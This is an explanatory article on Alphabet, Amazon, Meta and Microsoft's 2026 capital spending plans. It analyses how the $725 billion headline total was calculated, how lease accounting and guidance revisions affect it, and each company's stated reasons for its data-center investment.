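# Big Tech's $725 billion capital spending plan for 2026

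## What did the four companies announce in April 2026?

Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft are the four big American developers of data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence (AI). On 29 April 2026, all four reported their results for January to March and announced their spending plans for the whole year. The plans added up to as much as $725 billion, most of it for AI.

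The Financial Times compiled the $725 billion total from the four companies' results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). No company announced that total itself. The newspaper's own report, which The Irish Times ran as *Google outpaces rivals as Big Tech’s AI spending plans rise to $725bn* (2026), calculated a 77% rise from the 2025 figure of $410 billion, which was a record at the time. In February, the Financial Times had put the 2026 figure at $610 billion, according to The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*, gives just over $200 billion for 2024.

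The plans have changed since April. After the October results, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put them at $720 to $740 billion for the year. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion of that by the end of September.

### Capex, guidance and free cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as servers, buildings and land. It doesn't include salaries or electricity bills. Companies normally deduct salaries from profit straight away, but spread the cost of a server over the years they use it. So a company can report a healthy profit in a quarter when it pays out far more cash than it takes in.

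The industry calls the four companies hyperscalers, meaning companies that build and run data centers on the largest scale. Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) uses the term for only these four, but the definition varies, and so do the spending totals. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives a total of $828 billion for 2026 because he includes as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Without SpaceX, his total is $740 billion, the top of Fitzgerald's range.

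Guidance is a company's own public forecast of its results or spending. It is often a range, and the $725 billion total uses the top of each range, which is why it is given as "as much as $725 billion". Companies are not bound by their guidance and can change it. Between April and October, Amazon's figure rose from $200 billion to about $220 billion and Microsoft's fell from $190 billion to about $170 billion, according to the autumn results cited in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

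Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it pays for capital assets. Free cash flow is what remains after it pays for them, and it can go toward dividends, acquisitions, debt repayment or savings. Meta (2026) reported in its April release that its operations brought in $32.23 billion during the quarter. It spent $19.00 billion on property and equipment and $0.84 billion on paying off finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. That left free cash flow of $12.39 billion.

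The companies count leases differently in capex. Meta includes lease payments as it makes them, while Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease on the day the lease begins. That is why Microsoft's capex for the quarter ($31.9 billion) differed from the cash it paid for property and equipment ($30.9 billion), as chief financial officer Amy Hood explained on the earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). Its free cash flow of $15.8 billion is its operating cash flow of $46.7 billion minus the $30.9 billion in cash spending.

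Amazon's accounts best show why investors watch free cash flow. For the first quarter, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $30.3 billion, helped by a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its stake in the AI developer Anthropic. Its operations brought in $26.0 billion of cash that quarter, but it spent $43.2 billion on property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives. Over the twelve months to March, its free cash flow fell to $1.2 billion from $25.9 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30%.

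### Why the data centers come before the revenue

AI systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). According to Goldman, a single GPU from Nvidia, the leading maker, can cost up to $40,000, a server with eight of them hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a large cluster billions. The chips in a cluster exchange data constantly while they train or run a model, so they need fast switches and cables between them and a building with enough power and cooling for them all. This makes it hard for a company to buy a cluster in small pieces as customers arrive.

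Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of this computing power through their cloud services (Amazon Web Services, or AWS; Azure; and Google Cloud) to businesses and to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They also use a lot of it themselves for search, office software and AI research. Meta had no comparable cloud business in April and used its data centers for its own apps, advertising and AI models. Bloomberg noted that investors saw Meta's spending as riskier because the other three could rent out any capacity they didn't need.

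Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a letter to shareholders that AWS typically pays for land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers for them. Much of what AWS spends in 2026 will therefore earn its first revenue in 2027 and 2028. The buildings last 30 years or more, and the chips and servers last five or six. On Microsoft's call, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin had opened in April, six weeks ahead of schedule, which meant Microsoft could start booking revenue sooner.

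When a company with this cash cycle grows quickly, its free cash flow falls even if every project is sound. For example, suppose a company pays $100 million for a data center that brings in $30 million a year for five years, starting the next year, for a total of $150 million. If the company doubles its building every year, it is $100 million short in the first year. In the second it spends $200 million and takes in $30 million, and in the third it spends $400 million and takes in $90 million. The annual shortfall grows from $100 million to $170 million to $310 million, even though every data center is on course to make a profit. An outsider could not tell from the accounts for those three years whether the customers were going to leave in the fourth.

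Jassy was hopeful in his letter, writing that Amazon went through the same cycle in the first years of cloud computing and liked the results. That precedent offers limited support because the sums were much smaller. AWS had revenue of $58 million a year three years after its launch, while its AI business alone had passed $15 billion a year by early 2026. His better evidence is that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity AWS was paying for in 2026. Those commitments depend on the customers' ability to honour them, and one, from OpenAI, was worth more than $100 billion.

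Microsoft and Amazon both described strong demand in April. Hood told analysts that Microsoft expected to remain short of capacity at least through 2026, even with the extra investment. Jassy wrote that two large customers had each asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity on Graviton, its in-house general-purpose processor, and that Amazon had refused because other customers needed capacity too.

### Who raised their plans and who did not

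The usual summary of 29 April, that all four companies raised their spending plans, is wrong, or at least misleading, for two of them. The Financial Times line that Google and its peers "upped their AI infrastructure spending plans again" encourages this reading.

Alphabet raised its guidance by $5 billion at each end of the range, according to S&P Global (2026). Meta raised its own by $10 billion at each end. Amazon left its plan at about $200 billion. Microsoft's figure of roughly $190 billion was a first estimate, because its financial year ends in June and it had given no figure for the calendar year until that day. Gerut (2026), reporting for Fortune that evening, was nearly right to name Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but not Amazon, as the companies with billions more to spend. Amazon still spent the most that quarter, with cash capex of $43.2 billion according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com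 Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

| Company | 2026 plan before 29 April | 2026 plan on 29 April | Capex, January to March | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion | $35.7 billion | S&P Global |
| Amazon | about $200 billion | about $200 billion | $43.2 billion | Bloomberg, MarketBeat |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion | $19.8 billion | Meta |
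| Microsoft | no calendar-year figure | about $190 billion | $31.9 billion | Microsoft |

The correction changes what the jump from $610 billion to $725 billion means. At the top of their ranges, Alphabet and Meta together added $15 billion. The other $100 billion or so must come from Microsoft's new figure and from what the February estimate assumed about Microsoft and the ranges. Other totals from the start of the year were higher than $610 billion. Angelo (2026), also in Fortune, gave more than $630 billion in early February, and Fitzgerald's table for January has over $640 billion, including an estimate of at least $140 billion for Microsoft. Measured from Fitzgerald's total, the April increase is $85 billion or less. Much of the headline rise therefore came from replacing outside estimates for Microsoft with the company's own figure. That figure was still a surprise, since analysts had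 forecast $152 billion on average.

The companies had yet to spend most of the money. Their combined capex for the first quarter was $131 billion, 71% more than a year before, according to Tech Brew (2026), which cites the New York Times. That was less than a fifth of $725 billion, so to reach the full amount they would have had to spend nearly $200 billion in each of the three remaining quarters. On Microsoft's call, UBS analyst Karl Keirstead did the same calculation for that company and got about $120 billion for the second half of the year. When he asked Hood whether Microsoft could get enough components, she said she felt "quite good" about it.

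### What investors wanted to know

Other analysts on that call were more concerned with the return, which neither Nadella nor Hood quantified. Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked "who's paying for all this", given that the economy was not growing any faster and his bank's surveys of technology managers showed no rise in their overall budgets. Nadella replied that the money would come from what customers save or earn by using AI, and that Microsoft would increasingly charge for use on top of its price per user. Mark Moerdler of Bernstein said that investors were nervous because capex was growing so much faster than revenue. Hood answered that about two thirds of the quarter's spending had gone on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, that this spending tracks revenue closely, and that Microsoft had more than $600 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver.

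Rising component prices were another worry. Hood attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion to them, and Meta said they caused most of its increase, with memory chips the main factor. Some of the extra spending, though it was unclear how much, would therefore buy no additional computing power.

Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026 but had generated $1.2 billion of free cash flow over twelve months. That left little room to pay for growth from its own operations, and it had already taken in $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter. The companies might run short of electricity before they ran short of money. Goldman points out that a large AI data center can use as much electricity as a small city, and the companies were planning many of them at once.

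Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told the Financial Times that recent revenue growth showed the companies could afford the spending. "The bear thesis is garbage," he said. Dec Mullarkey of the asset manager SLC Management told the same newspaper that investors feared Meta was turning from a business that needed little capital into a "capital-intensive incinerator". Thill was speaking of the big companies as a group and Mullarkey only of Meta, but both may have been right, since a company can afford spending that worries its shareholders. Neither could know in April whether customers would still want all this capacity, at a price that covers its cost, once the buildings open in 2027 and 2028.

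## How is the $725 billion figure calculated?

The total adds four forecasts: $200 billion for Amazon, $190 billion for Alphabet, $190 billion for Microsoft and $145 billion for Meta. Alphabet and Meta gave ranges, and the total uses the top of each. Using the bottom of those ranges ($180 billion and $125 billion) gives $695 billion, and using the midpoints gives $710 billion. Amazon and Microsoft each gave a single approximate figure. If Amazon alone missed its figure by 5%, the total would change by $10 billion, as much as the full width of Alphabet's range.

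Compared with the Financial Times figure of $410 billion for 2025, spending grows by 77% at the top of the 2026 range, 73% at the midpoint and 70% at the bottom. The top proved closer than the midpoint, which is normally the safer forecast. By October, according to Fitzgerald, Alphabet's whole range had moved above its April maximum, and Meta had raised the bottom of its range to $135 billion without changing the top.

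### The 2025 and February baselines

The growth rate depends just as much on the 2025 figure, and The Decoder published two in one article. The text repeats the $410 billion total, which gives an increase of 77%. The table lists $132 billion for Amazon, $92 billion for Alphabet, $71 billion for Meta and $65 billion for Microsoft, which add up to $360 billion and give an increase of 101%. If the Financial Times used about the same figures for the first three companies, which total $295 billion, it must have had about $115 billion for Microsoft, and the whole $50 billion gap comes from Microsoft.

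The better baseline is $410 billion, because Microsoft's capex for calendar 2025 cannot have been $65 billion. The company spent $34.9 billion in July to September 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Chief financial officer Amy Hood said in April that the $31.9 billion for January to March 2026 was down from the quarter before, so capex for the second half of 2025 alone was more than $66 billion. The $65 billion is probably for Microsoft's fiscal year, which ended in June 2025, before both of those quarters. It may also leave out finance leases.

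The mistake also makes Microsoft's spending growth look by far the fastest in The Decoder's table, at 192%. From a base of $115 billion, its planned increase is about 65%, well below the increases at Alphabet and Meta, which would both roughly double their spending at the top of their planned ranges.

Estimates for 2024 differ too. Fitzgerald writes that the four companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. That implies about $250 billion for 2024, whereas Goldman's figure is just over $200 billion. Calculating a growth rate from different publications' figures can therefore give a badly wrong result.

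The February forecasts for 2026 ranged from $610 billion in the Financial Times to $650 billion in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The difference is again probably due to Microsoft. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had given guidance totaling $490 billion to $520 billion, which leaves $90 billion to $120 billion for Microsoft in the lower forecast and $130 billion to $160 billion in the higher one. Bloomberg described the whole $650 billion as the companies' own forecasts, although Microsoft's share can only have been an estimate.

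Bloomberg's total was still the more realistic of the two. Microsoft had just spent more than $66 billion in six months, a pace of over $130 billion a year, so the lower total makes sense only if Microsoft was about to slow down or the newspaper measured its spending more narrowly. April's $725 billion figure is $75 billion (12%) higher than Bloomberg's $650 billion and $115 billion (19%) higher than the newspaper's $610 billion.

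### Three ways to count a lease

The four forecasts measure slightly different things, mainly because they treat leases differently. A company that needs a data center can build one or rent one from a developer for ten or twenty years. US accounting rules classify such a rental as a finance lease if it resembles a purchase, because the tenant uses up most of the building's life or pays for most of its value. Otherwise it is an operating lease, which resembles ordinary rent, and the owner gets back a building with years of use left. Both kinds of lease put an asset and a liability on the tenant's balance sheet, but operating leases are not counted in capex.

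The $725 billion total for 2026 counts finance leases differently depending on the company. If Microsoft took a 15-year finance lease on a $1.5 billion data center, it would add the full $1.5 billion to its capex in the quarter when the lease starts. For the same lease, Meta would add only the principal it repays, which is about $100 million a year for 15 years, ignoring interest. Amazon would add nothing, because its guidance covers only "cash capex", which excludes finance leases.

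Hood said on the April call that $4.7 billion of Microsoft's $31.9 billion of capex in January to March was new finance leases. These were mainly for large data center sites. The other $27.2 billion was equipment and construction. Microsoft paid more than that in cash during the quarter, $30.9 billion, because some payments were for goods that had arrived earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks Microsoft's property accounts, uses the same components and finds that cash spending and new finance leases explain most of what the company adds, while changes in unpaid bills explain much of the rest.

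In the next quarter, Microsoft had capex of $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, and paid $35.8 billion in cash. Over the half-year, its capex was $72.9 billion and its cash spending $66.7 billion. If that ratio held for the whole $190 billion, Microsoft's plan would be about $174 billion on Amazon's cash measure. Subtracting Meta's much smaller lease payments as well brings the four companies' total to about $705 billion. This estimate is rough because large leases start at irregular intervals. The mixed definitions appear to inflate the $725 billion by about 3%, which is less than the difference between using the top and bottom of the ranges.

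The definitions cause more trouble when someone subtracts spending to date from a full-year forecast. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion for January to September, including $132 billion for Alphabet, $86 billion for Meta and $118 billion for Microsoft, which leaves about $179 billion for Amazon. Amazon forecasts about $220 billion for the year, which would leave only about $41 billion for the fourth quarter, after $78.7 billion in the third. Such a drop is hard to believe when the company expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. The low figure must be at least partly due to Fitzgerald including Amazon's finance leases, as he notes, while the company's forecast covers only cash. Amazon could therefore pass $220 billion on his count and still meet its own forecast.

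Microsoft's figures are more consistent. Its $118 billion for the first nine months, plus the "over $50 billion" Hood expected for the last three, comes to about $170 billion, which matches its October guidance.

### Spending that is not for AI, and AI spending outside the total

The $725 billion includes some spending unrelated to AI, although The Decoder describes it all as AI spending. Amazon also buys warehouses, delivery equipment and satellites for its internet service. For the third quarter, Fitzgerald gives capex of $51.1 billion at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, out of $78.7 billion for the company. That is 65%, although he puts the share at over 73%. The growth rates he gives imply a share of about 79% in the second quarter. If between a fifth and a third of Amazon's April plan went to its other businesses, $40 to $70 billion of the $725 billion had little to do with data centers.

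AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases, so its share is only an upper limit for AI. Hood said the processors Microsoft bought in the second quarter serve both AI and other computing. Part of Microsoft's spending also replaces old servers and networking equipment without adding capacity. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to track the growth of Microsoft's total property. When the company scraps an old server and buys a new one, capex counts the whole purchase, but the property total rises only by the difference in cost. Alphabet came closest to describing its spending as AI spending, saying that "the vast majority" of its third-quarter capex went to technical infrastructure that supports its AI investments. Most of the $725 billion is clearly for AI, but the exact share can't be calculated from the companies' figures.

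The total leaves out other AI spending, and operating leases are the largest regular omission. Meta reported that the value of its operating leases rose from $20.4 billion to $23.3 billion during the first quarter, after write-downs. Adding that increase to its capex of $19.8 billion would raise the quarter's figure by about 15%, although some of the leases may be for offices.

Joint ventures are harder to classify. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Its share of the cost is $8.2 billion, and Fitzgerald doesn't know whether Meta will report that as capex or only as an investment on its balance sheet. The other owners' $32.8 billion will not appear in Meta's capex, even though the sites are being built for Meta to rent from 2028 and 2029.

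The total also excludes contracts for later years because it measures one year's spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. BTW Media reports that Microsoft had $329.1 billion in data center leases that had not started, compared with $92.7 billion in unstarted leases, mostly for data centers, in June 2025. The share of these leases that Microsoft eventually counts as capex depends on each lease's category, and in July 2026 Microsoft changed an assumption that determines the category.

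### Microsoft's reclassification of leases

An asset's useful life is the number of years a company expects to use it. Microsoft raised this figure for data centers and offices from 15 years to 25 when its new fiscal year began on 1 July 2026. On the July call, Hood attributed the change to the company's experience with its buildings and its plans for them (Microsoft (2026)). Alphabet uses lives of seven to 40 years for its data centers, so the new figure is not unusual. Hood expected the change to have little effect on the year's operating profit but a larger effect on capex, because more of the company's future data center leases would become operating leases.

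Hood didn't explain the mechanism on the call, but it follows from the accounting rules. A lease counts as a finance lease if it meets any one of several tests, such as covering the major part of the asset's remaining economic life, which companies commonly set at 75%. For a new building, that means a lease of more than about 11 years if the building's life is 15 years, or almost 19 if it is 25. Lengthening the life from 15 to 25 years can therefore turn a 15-year lease from a finance lease into an operating lease, even though the building and the rent stay the same. The lease remains a finance lease if it meets another test, such as having payments that cover nearly the full value of the building, which explains why the change affects only some of Microsoft's leases.

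As a result, Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex guidance from roughly $190 billion to about $175 billion. Hood said that, apart from this effect, the company's investment plans for the year were unchanged. Dan Romanoff, an analyst at Morningstar, gave the same explanation in a note quoted by CFO Dive, and BTW Media noted that Microsoft had not said it was cutting $15 billion of physical infrastructure from its plans. Both relied on Hood's account, so neither independently confirms it.

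The size of the adjustment is harder to check, because outsiders would need a list of the leases. The new lives took effect in July, so the whole $15 billion has to come from leases starting in the second half of the year. All the finance leases that Microsoft began in the first half came to only $10.3 billion, so the company must have expected far more leasing after June. That is plausible, since its April plan implied about $117 billion of capex in the second half, up from $73 billion in the first.

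In October Microsoft lowered its guidance again, to about $170 billion, for a different reason. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that other companies had been late to deliver computing capacity Microsoft was expecting. Some of these contracts, for the use of GPUs, slipped into the first half of 2027, according to *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider. A late service contract would not normally reduce capex, so Microsoft presumably treats at least some of them as finance leases. This $5 billion really did move out of 2026, and a comparison with April should leave it out.

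The $15 billion, by contrast, has to be added back, as it is in the last column of the table. No company has published these totals, which are calculated from the companies' rounded figures.

| Company | Guidance on 29 April | Guidance in October | October guidance on April's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | about $220 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
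| Meta | $125–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $190 billion | about $170 billion | about $185 billion |
| Total | $695–725 billion | $720–740 billion | $735–755 billion |

Between April and October, the published totals rose by $25 billion at the bottom of the ranges and $15 billion at the top. Under April's definition, they rose by $40 billion at the bottom and $30 billion at the top. Growth over 2025's $410 billion is 79% to 84% under that definition, compared with 76% to 80% in the published figures.

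Microsoft's $170 billion figure uses the old building lives for the first half of 2026 and the new ones for the second half. In 2027, the new lives will apply to all four quarters. Unless analysts adjust for this, comparing Microsoft's 2027 capex with its 2026 or 2025 capex is likely to understate how much its use of data centers has grown.

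## What does each company plan to spend, and why?

Between February and October 2026, Alphabet raised its spending plan twice and Amazon once. Meta raised the top of its range once and the bottom three times. Microsoft gave its first figure in April and then lowered it twice. The table shows the guidance in billions of dollars. The July and October figures come from Fitzgerald.

| Company | Early 2026 | April | July | October |
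|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | about 200 | about 200 | about 220 | about 220 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | none | about 190 | about 175 | about 170 |
| Total | – | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The April increases added little computing capacity to the plans from the start of the year. Alphabet's extra $5 billion came from an acquisition, and Meta attributed most of its extra $10 billion to higher component prices. The larger increases came in July, when Alphabet added $15 billion and Amazon added $20 billion. The upper end of the published total rose by only $20 billion that month because Microsoft's reclassification of leases reduced it by $15 billion.

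### Alphabet

On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi gave the company's first forecast of its 2026 capital spending, about double the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025. She said Alphabet would use the new computing capacity to train AI models at its Google DeepMind lab, improve Google's consumer services and advertisers' returns, and serve cloud customers. Some of the money would also go to Alphabet's newer businesses, a group that includes the self-driving car company Waymo.

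Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked whether Alphabet worked toward a target for profit or free cash flow. Ashkenazi instead described how the company decides what to spend. She said it estimates how much each investment requested by its teams or customers could earn in the near and long term, sets a total that leaves its finances healthy, and divides that total among its businesses. She gave no minimum return, so outsiders cannot check whether the least promising projects meet one.

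Chief executive Sundar Pichai said on the same call that he expected capacity to stay short all year. How much of the gap Alphabet could close in 2026 depended on what it had built in earlier years, and much of the 2026 budget will serve demand in later years. The shortage is therefore only indirect evidence that the budget is needed.

The whole increase in Alphabet's planned spending between February and April came from Intersect, an energy developer that Alphabet had finished buying in March. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi said the company was updating its range "to now include investment related to the acquisition", and gave no other reason.

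Ashkenazi said on that call that Alphabet's capex would "significantly increase" in 2027. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked whether the company's current spending path could serve all the cloud contracts it had signed. Ashkenazi said demand was strong across the business and promised a figure for 2027 on a later call. Pichai added that cloud revenue would have been higher in the quarter if Google could have met demand.

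In June, Pichai made the case for the spending to investors who were buying about $85 billion of new Alphabet shares. According to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026), he told them that AI was expanding the use of Search as well as speeding up the cloud business. The effect on Search matters for the return on the spending because most of Alphabet's profit still comes from Search, YouTube and its other consumer services.

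Ashkenazi attributed the July increase mainly to faster delivery of capacity, which suggests that Alphabet would otherwise have spent some of the extra $15 billion in 2027. She still expected a significant increase in 2027, as she had said before. The new range surprised analysts. Even the bottom of it was $7 billion above their consensus before the results, which was $187.8 billion according to S&P Global (2026).

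Alphabet also said in July that it would rent more computing capacity from other companies until its own was ready. S&P Global notes that this capacity costs more and would put modest pressure on profit margins in the third quarter. The decision is better evidence of a shortage than executives' statements about demand, because a company with idle servers would have no reason to pay extra for someone else's.

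When asked in July how she decided on Alphabet's 2027 spending, Ashkenazi said the company would keep investing as long as it saw attractive returns. That rule sets no maximum, and it depends on forecasts of demand several years ahead.

In October, Alphabet left its 2026 spending range unchanged. Its capital spending rose every quarter, from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Over that year, it rose from 23% of revenue to 40%.

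Alphabet has already contracted for part of its later spending. Its purchase commitments grew from more than $800 billion in July (Fortune, 2026) to $924 billion at the end of September. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they extend past 2031. These commitments make a large increase in 2027 more believable, but they aren't a forecast of capex because they also cover energy and parts for the TPU systems that Google sells to customers.

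### Amazon

In July, Amazon forecast spending of about $220 billion, and it confirmed that figure in October. Most of the money was for AWS, and the company planned a further increase in 2027.

Fitzgerald reports that Amazon justified its spending by saying AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That would nearly double AWS's revenue in two years, and Amazon said annual revenue could reach $1 trillion within five to ten years. It also said that customers who buy AI services go on to buy more ordinary computing, storage and networking. If so, the return on an AI data center is higher than its AI revenue alone would suggest.

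The $1 trillion forecast only weakly supports the 2026 budget. Amazon's chips and servers last five or six years, so most of the ones bought in 2026 will be at or near the end of their lives when the five-to-ten-year period begins. The buildings will still be in use, but Amazon would have to earn most of that revenue with equipment it has not bought yet. The forecast for 2027 and 2028 is more relevant because the 2026 equipment will be in use in both years.

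When an analyst asked about the capital spending this growth would require, chief executive Andy Jassy acknowledged that the amount was "meaningful". He said it might be more convenient to spread it over 25 years, but the opportunity was not arriving that slowly. "We can fund this plan," he said. Amazon's free cash flow was negative that quarter, so its operations alone are not covering the plan for now. Jassy's confidence therefore depends on Amazon's access to outside money as well as on AWS's growth.

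The latest jump in Amazon's spending may be less related to AI than Alphabet's. Amazon's capex, including finance leases, rose 44% from the second quarter to the third, to $78.7 billion, while AWS's capex rose only 18%, to $51.1 billion. On those figures, about two thirds of the $24 billion increase came from outside AWS. Fitzgerald gives AWS a higher share of the quarter's spending, 73%, but even then about 40% of the increase would have come from Amazon's other businesses.

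### Microsoft

Microsoft's managers gave two arguments for the $190 billion in spending they announced in April. On that month's call, chief financial officer Amy Hood argued from the company's existing business, citing signs of higher demand, growing use of its products, efficiency gains and contracts it still had to fulfil.

Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella argued that the company had to build data centers before demand appeared. He said an AI feature can fail until a better model arrives and then suddenly work, as happened with an Excel mode that carries out tasks for the user. Use can then rise faster than a company can add capacity. This is a reason to build some capacity in advance, but it could be used to justify almost any budget.

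Microsoft's July results supported Hood's account of a shortage. In April she had forecast that Azure would grow 39% to 40% in the following quarter, excluding exchange-rate effects, and it grew 43%. On the July call, she said Microsoft had got more out of its existing processors and installed new ones faster, and that customers had quickly bought the extra capacity. Some of the faster growth came from a new pricing model for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, rather than from relieving the shortage. Nadella said Microsoft was still on track to roughly double its total capacity in two years.

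Mark Moerdler of Bernstein then asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry built too much. Hood answered that processors were the largest part of the spending and had fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could slow its purchases if demand changed. It could also delay construction, or finish a building and install the processors later. She added that Microsoft had customers in many countries and industries, and that its own applications could also use the capacity.

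This flexibility applies only to equipment Microsoft has not yet ordered. The processors already in its data centers lose value whether or not customers use them. Microsoft also can't easily postpone the data center leases it has signed but not started, which were worth $329 billion. Hood's answer is good evidence that Microsoft could cut spending quickly in a downturn, but weaker evidence that it could avoid losses on what it had already spent.

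Microsoft said it made the October cut because other companies had delivered capacity late, and its quarterly figures fit that explanation. In July, Hood forecast capex of more than $50 billion for July to September. Fitzgerald's total for the first nine months implies that Microsoft spent about $45 billion that quarter, at least $5 billion less than forecast. The new guidance leaves about $52 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly what the old guidance would have left if the third quarter had gone to plan. Microsoft therefore doesn't expect to catch up by year-end, and most of the missing spending should fall in 2027.

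Hood's forecast for the next year is less firm than Alphabet's and Amazon's. She said in July that capex would grow in the fiscal year that ends in June 2027. Microsoft expects to spend about $97 billion in the first half of that fiscal year, up from more than $66 billion a year earlier. Capex for the full fiscal year could therefore grow even if Microsoft spent less in the first half of 2027 than in the first half of 2026.

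### Meta

A company usually narrows its spending range during the year as it learns more about deliveries and prices. Meta did so in July and October by raising only the bottom of its range. The midpoint rose from $125 billion at the start of the year to $140 billion.

In October, Meta's management defended the cost of Muse, its AI model. Fitzgerald quotes them as saying that Muse needs a lot of computing power to run, but that they expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would make Muse profitable once its revenue had grown enough.

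The argument depends on two uncertain things, a fall in Muse's running costs and growth in revenue, and the first could also be a reason to spend less. If Muse becomes ten times cheaper to run, Meta can serve the same amount of use with about a tenth of the computing power. It would then need more data centers only if people used Muse far more, or if Meta had other uses for the data centers, such as training new models or choosing advertisements. Meta's executives may well expect all of this.

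### Why Meta's position is different

In October, as in April, Meta mainly used its data centers for its own products, while the other three could rent out spare capacity to waiting customers. Meta defended the spending by citing one of its own products, although its mention of revenue from Muse suggests that it hopes to earn money from AI in ways other than advertising. Selling access to a model is still riskier than renting out servers, because customers have to want that particular model, while a cloud company can rent its servers even to people who prefer a competitor's model.

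The cloud companies are also large users of their own capacity, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. Pichai said in April that when Google divides scarce computing power, it starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train its most advanced models, then plans for Search, YouTube and the cloud business. Microsoft likewise divides new capacity among Azure customers, its own applications, research and the replacement of old servers.

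When these companies say that demand exceeds supply, they include demand from their own researchers and product teams. A research team's request for more processors doesn't show that the capacity is worth its price, the way an outside customer's signed contract does. A company could therefore have many paying customers waiting and still be spending too much on its own models.

Renting out surplus capacity also works best when only one company has any. If businesses bought less AI than expected, all three cloud companies would have spare servers at the same time, and rental prices would fall. Their varied customers offer some protection. Hood said in July that nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the previous fiscal year came from customers other than frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Meta could also rent out servers then, but it would be entering a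 market with too many sellers.

The cloud companies have an advantage, but it mainly protects them if their own products fail and would help them much less in an industry-wide slump.

### What remains for the fourth quarter

The next table shows the four companies' quarterly spending in billions of dollars. Amazon's figures include finance leases, and those for its first two quarters are calculated from Fitzgerald's totals and growth rates.

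| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months | Left under October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 132 | 63–73 |
| Amazon | about 46 | about 55 | 78.7 | about 179 | unclear |
| Meta | 19.8 | about 31 | 34.9 | 86 | 49–59 |
| Microsoft | 31.9 | 41.0 | about 45 | about 118 | about 52 |
| Total | about 133 | about 172 | about 210 | over 515 | see below |

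Subtracting the first three quarters' $515 billion from the full-year guidance of $720 billion to $740 billion leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter. That is close to the third quarter's $210 billion and would mean that spending had almost stopped growing.

Guidance from Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, however, implies that their combined spending will rise 25% to 40% in the fourth quarter, from about $131 billion in the third to between $164 billion and $184 billion. The simple subtraction does not show this increase because the mismatch over finance leases leaves only about $41 billion for Amazon.

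If Amazon instead spent as much as it did in the third quarter, the four companies would spend $243 billion to $263 billion in the fourth. The total for the year, including Amazon's finance leases, would be about $760 billion to $780 billion. Amazon may well spend less, but if the other three meet their guidance, combined fourth-quarter spending is still more likely to be near $250 billion than near $205 billion.

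The companies may not spend as much as they plan. Alphabet has to spend 23% more in the fourth quarter than in the third to reach the bottom of its range. This is achievable, since its spending rose 28% and 26% in the first two quarters of the year and 14% in the third. Reaching the top of the range would take a 42% increase, more than in any of those quarters. Rijo makes the same calculation of Alphabet's remaining spending and notes that the company plans to spend even more at the end of the year.

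Meta has further to go, needing to spend 41% more in the fourth quarter than in the third to reach the bottom of its range and 70% more to reach the top. It raised the bottom of that range at the end of October, a month into the fourth quarter, so it presumably had large deliveries on the way. Ashkenazi warned in February that supply, component prices and the timing of payments could change Alphabet's reported capex, and the same is true of Meta's. A shortfall at either company would probably mean that equipment was late, as at Microsoft, and that the company would pay for it in early 2027.

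### Forecasts for 2027

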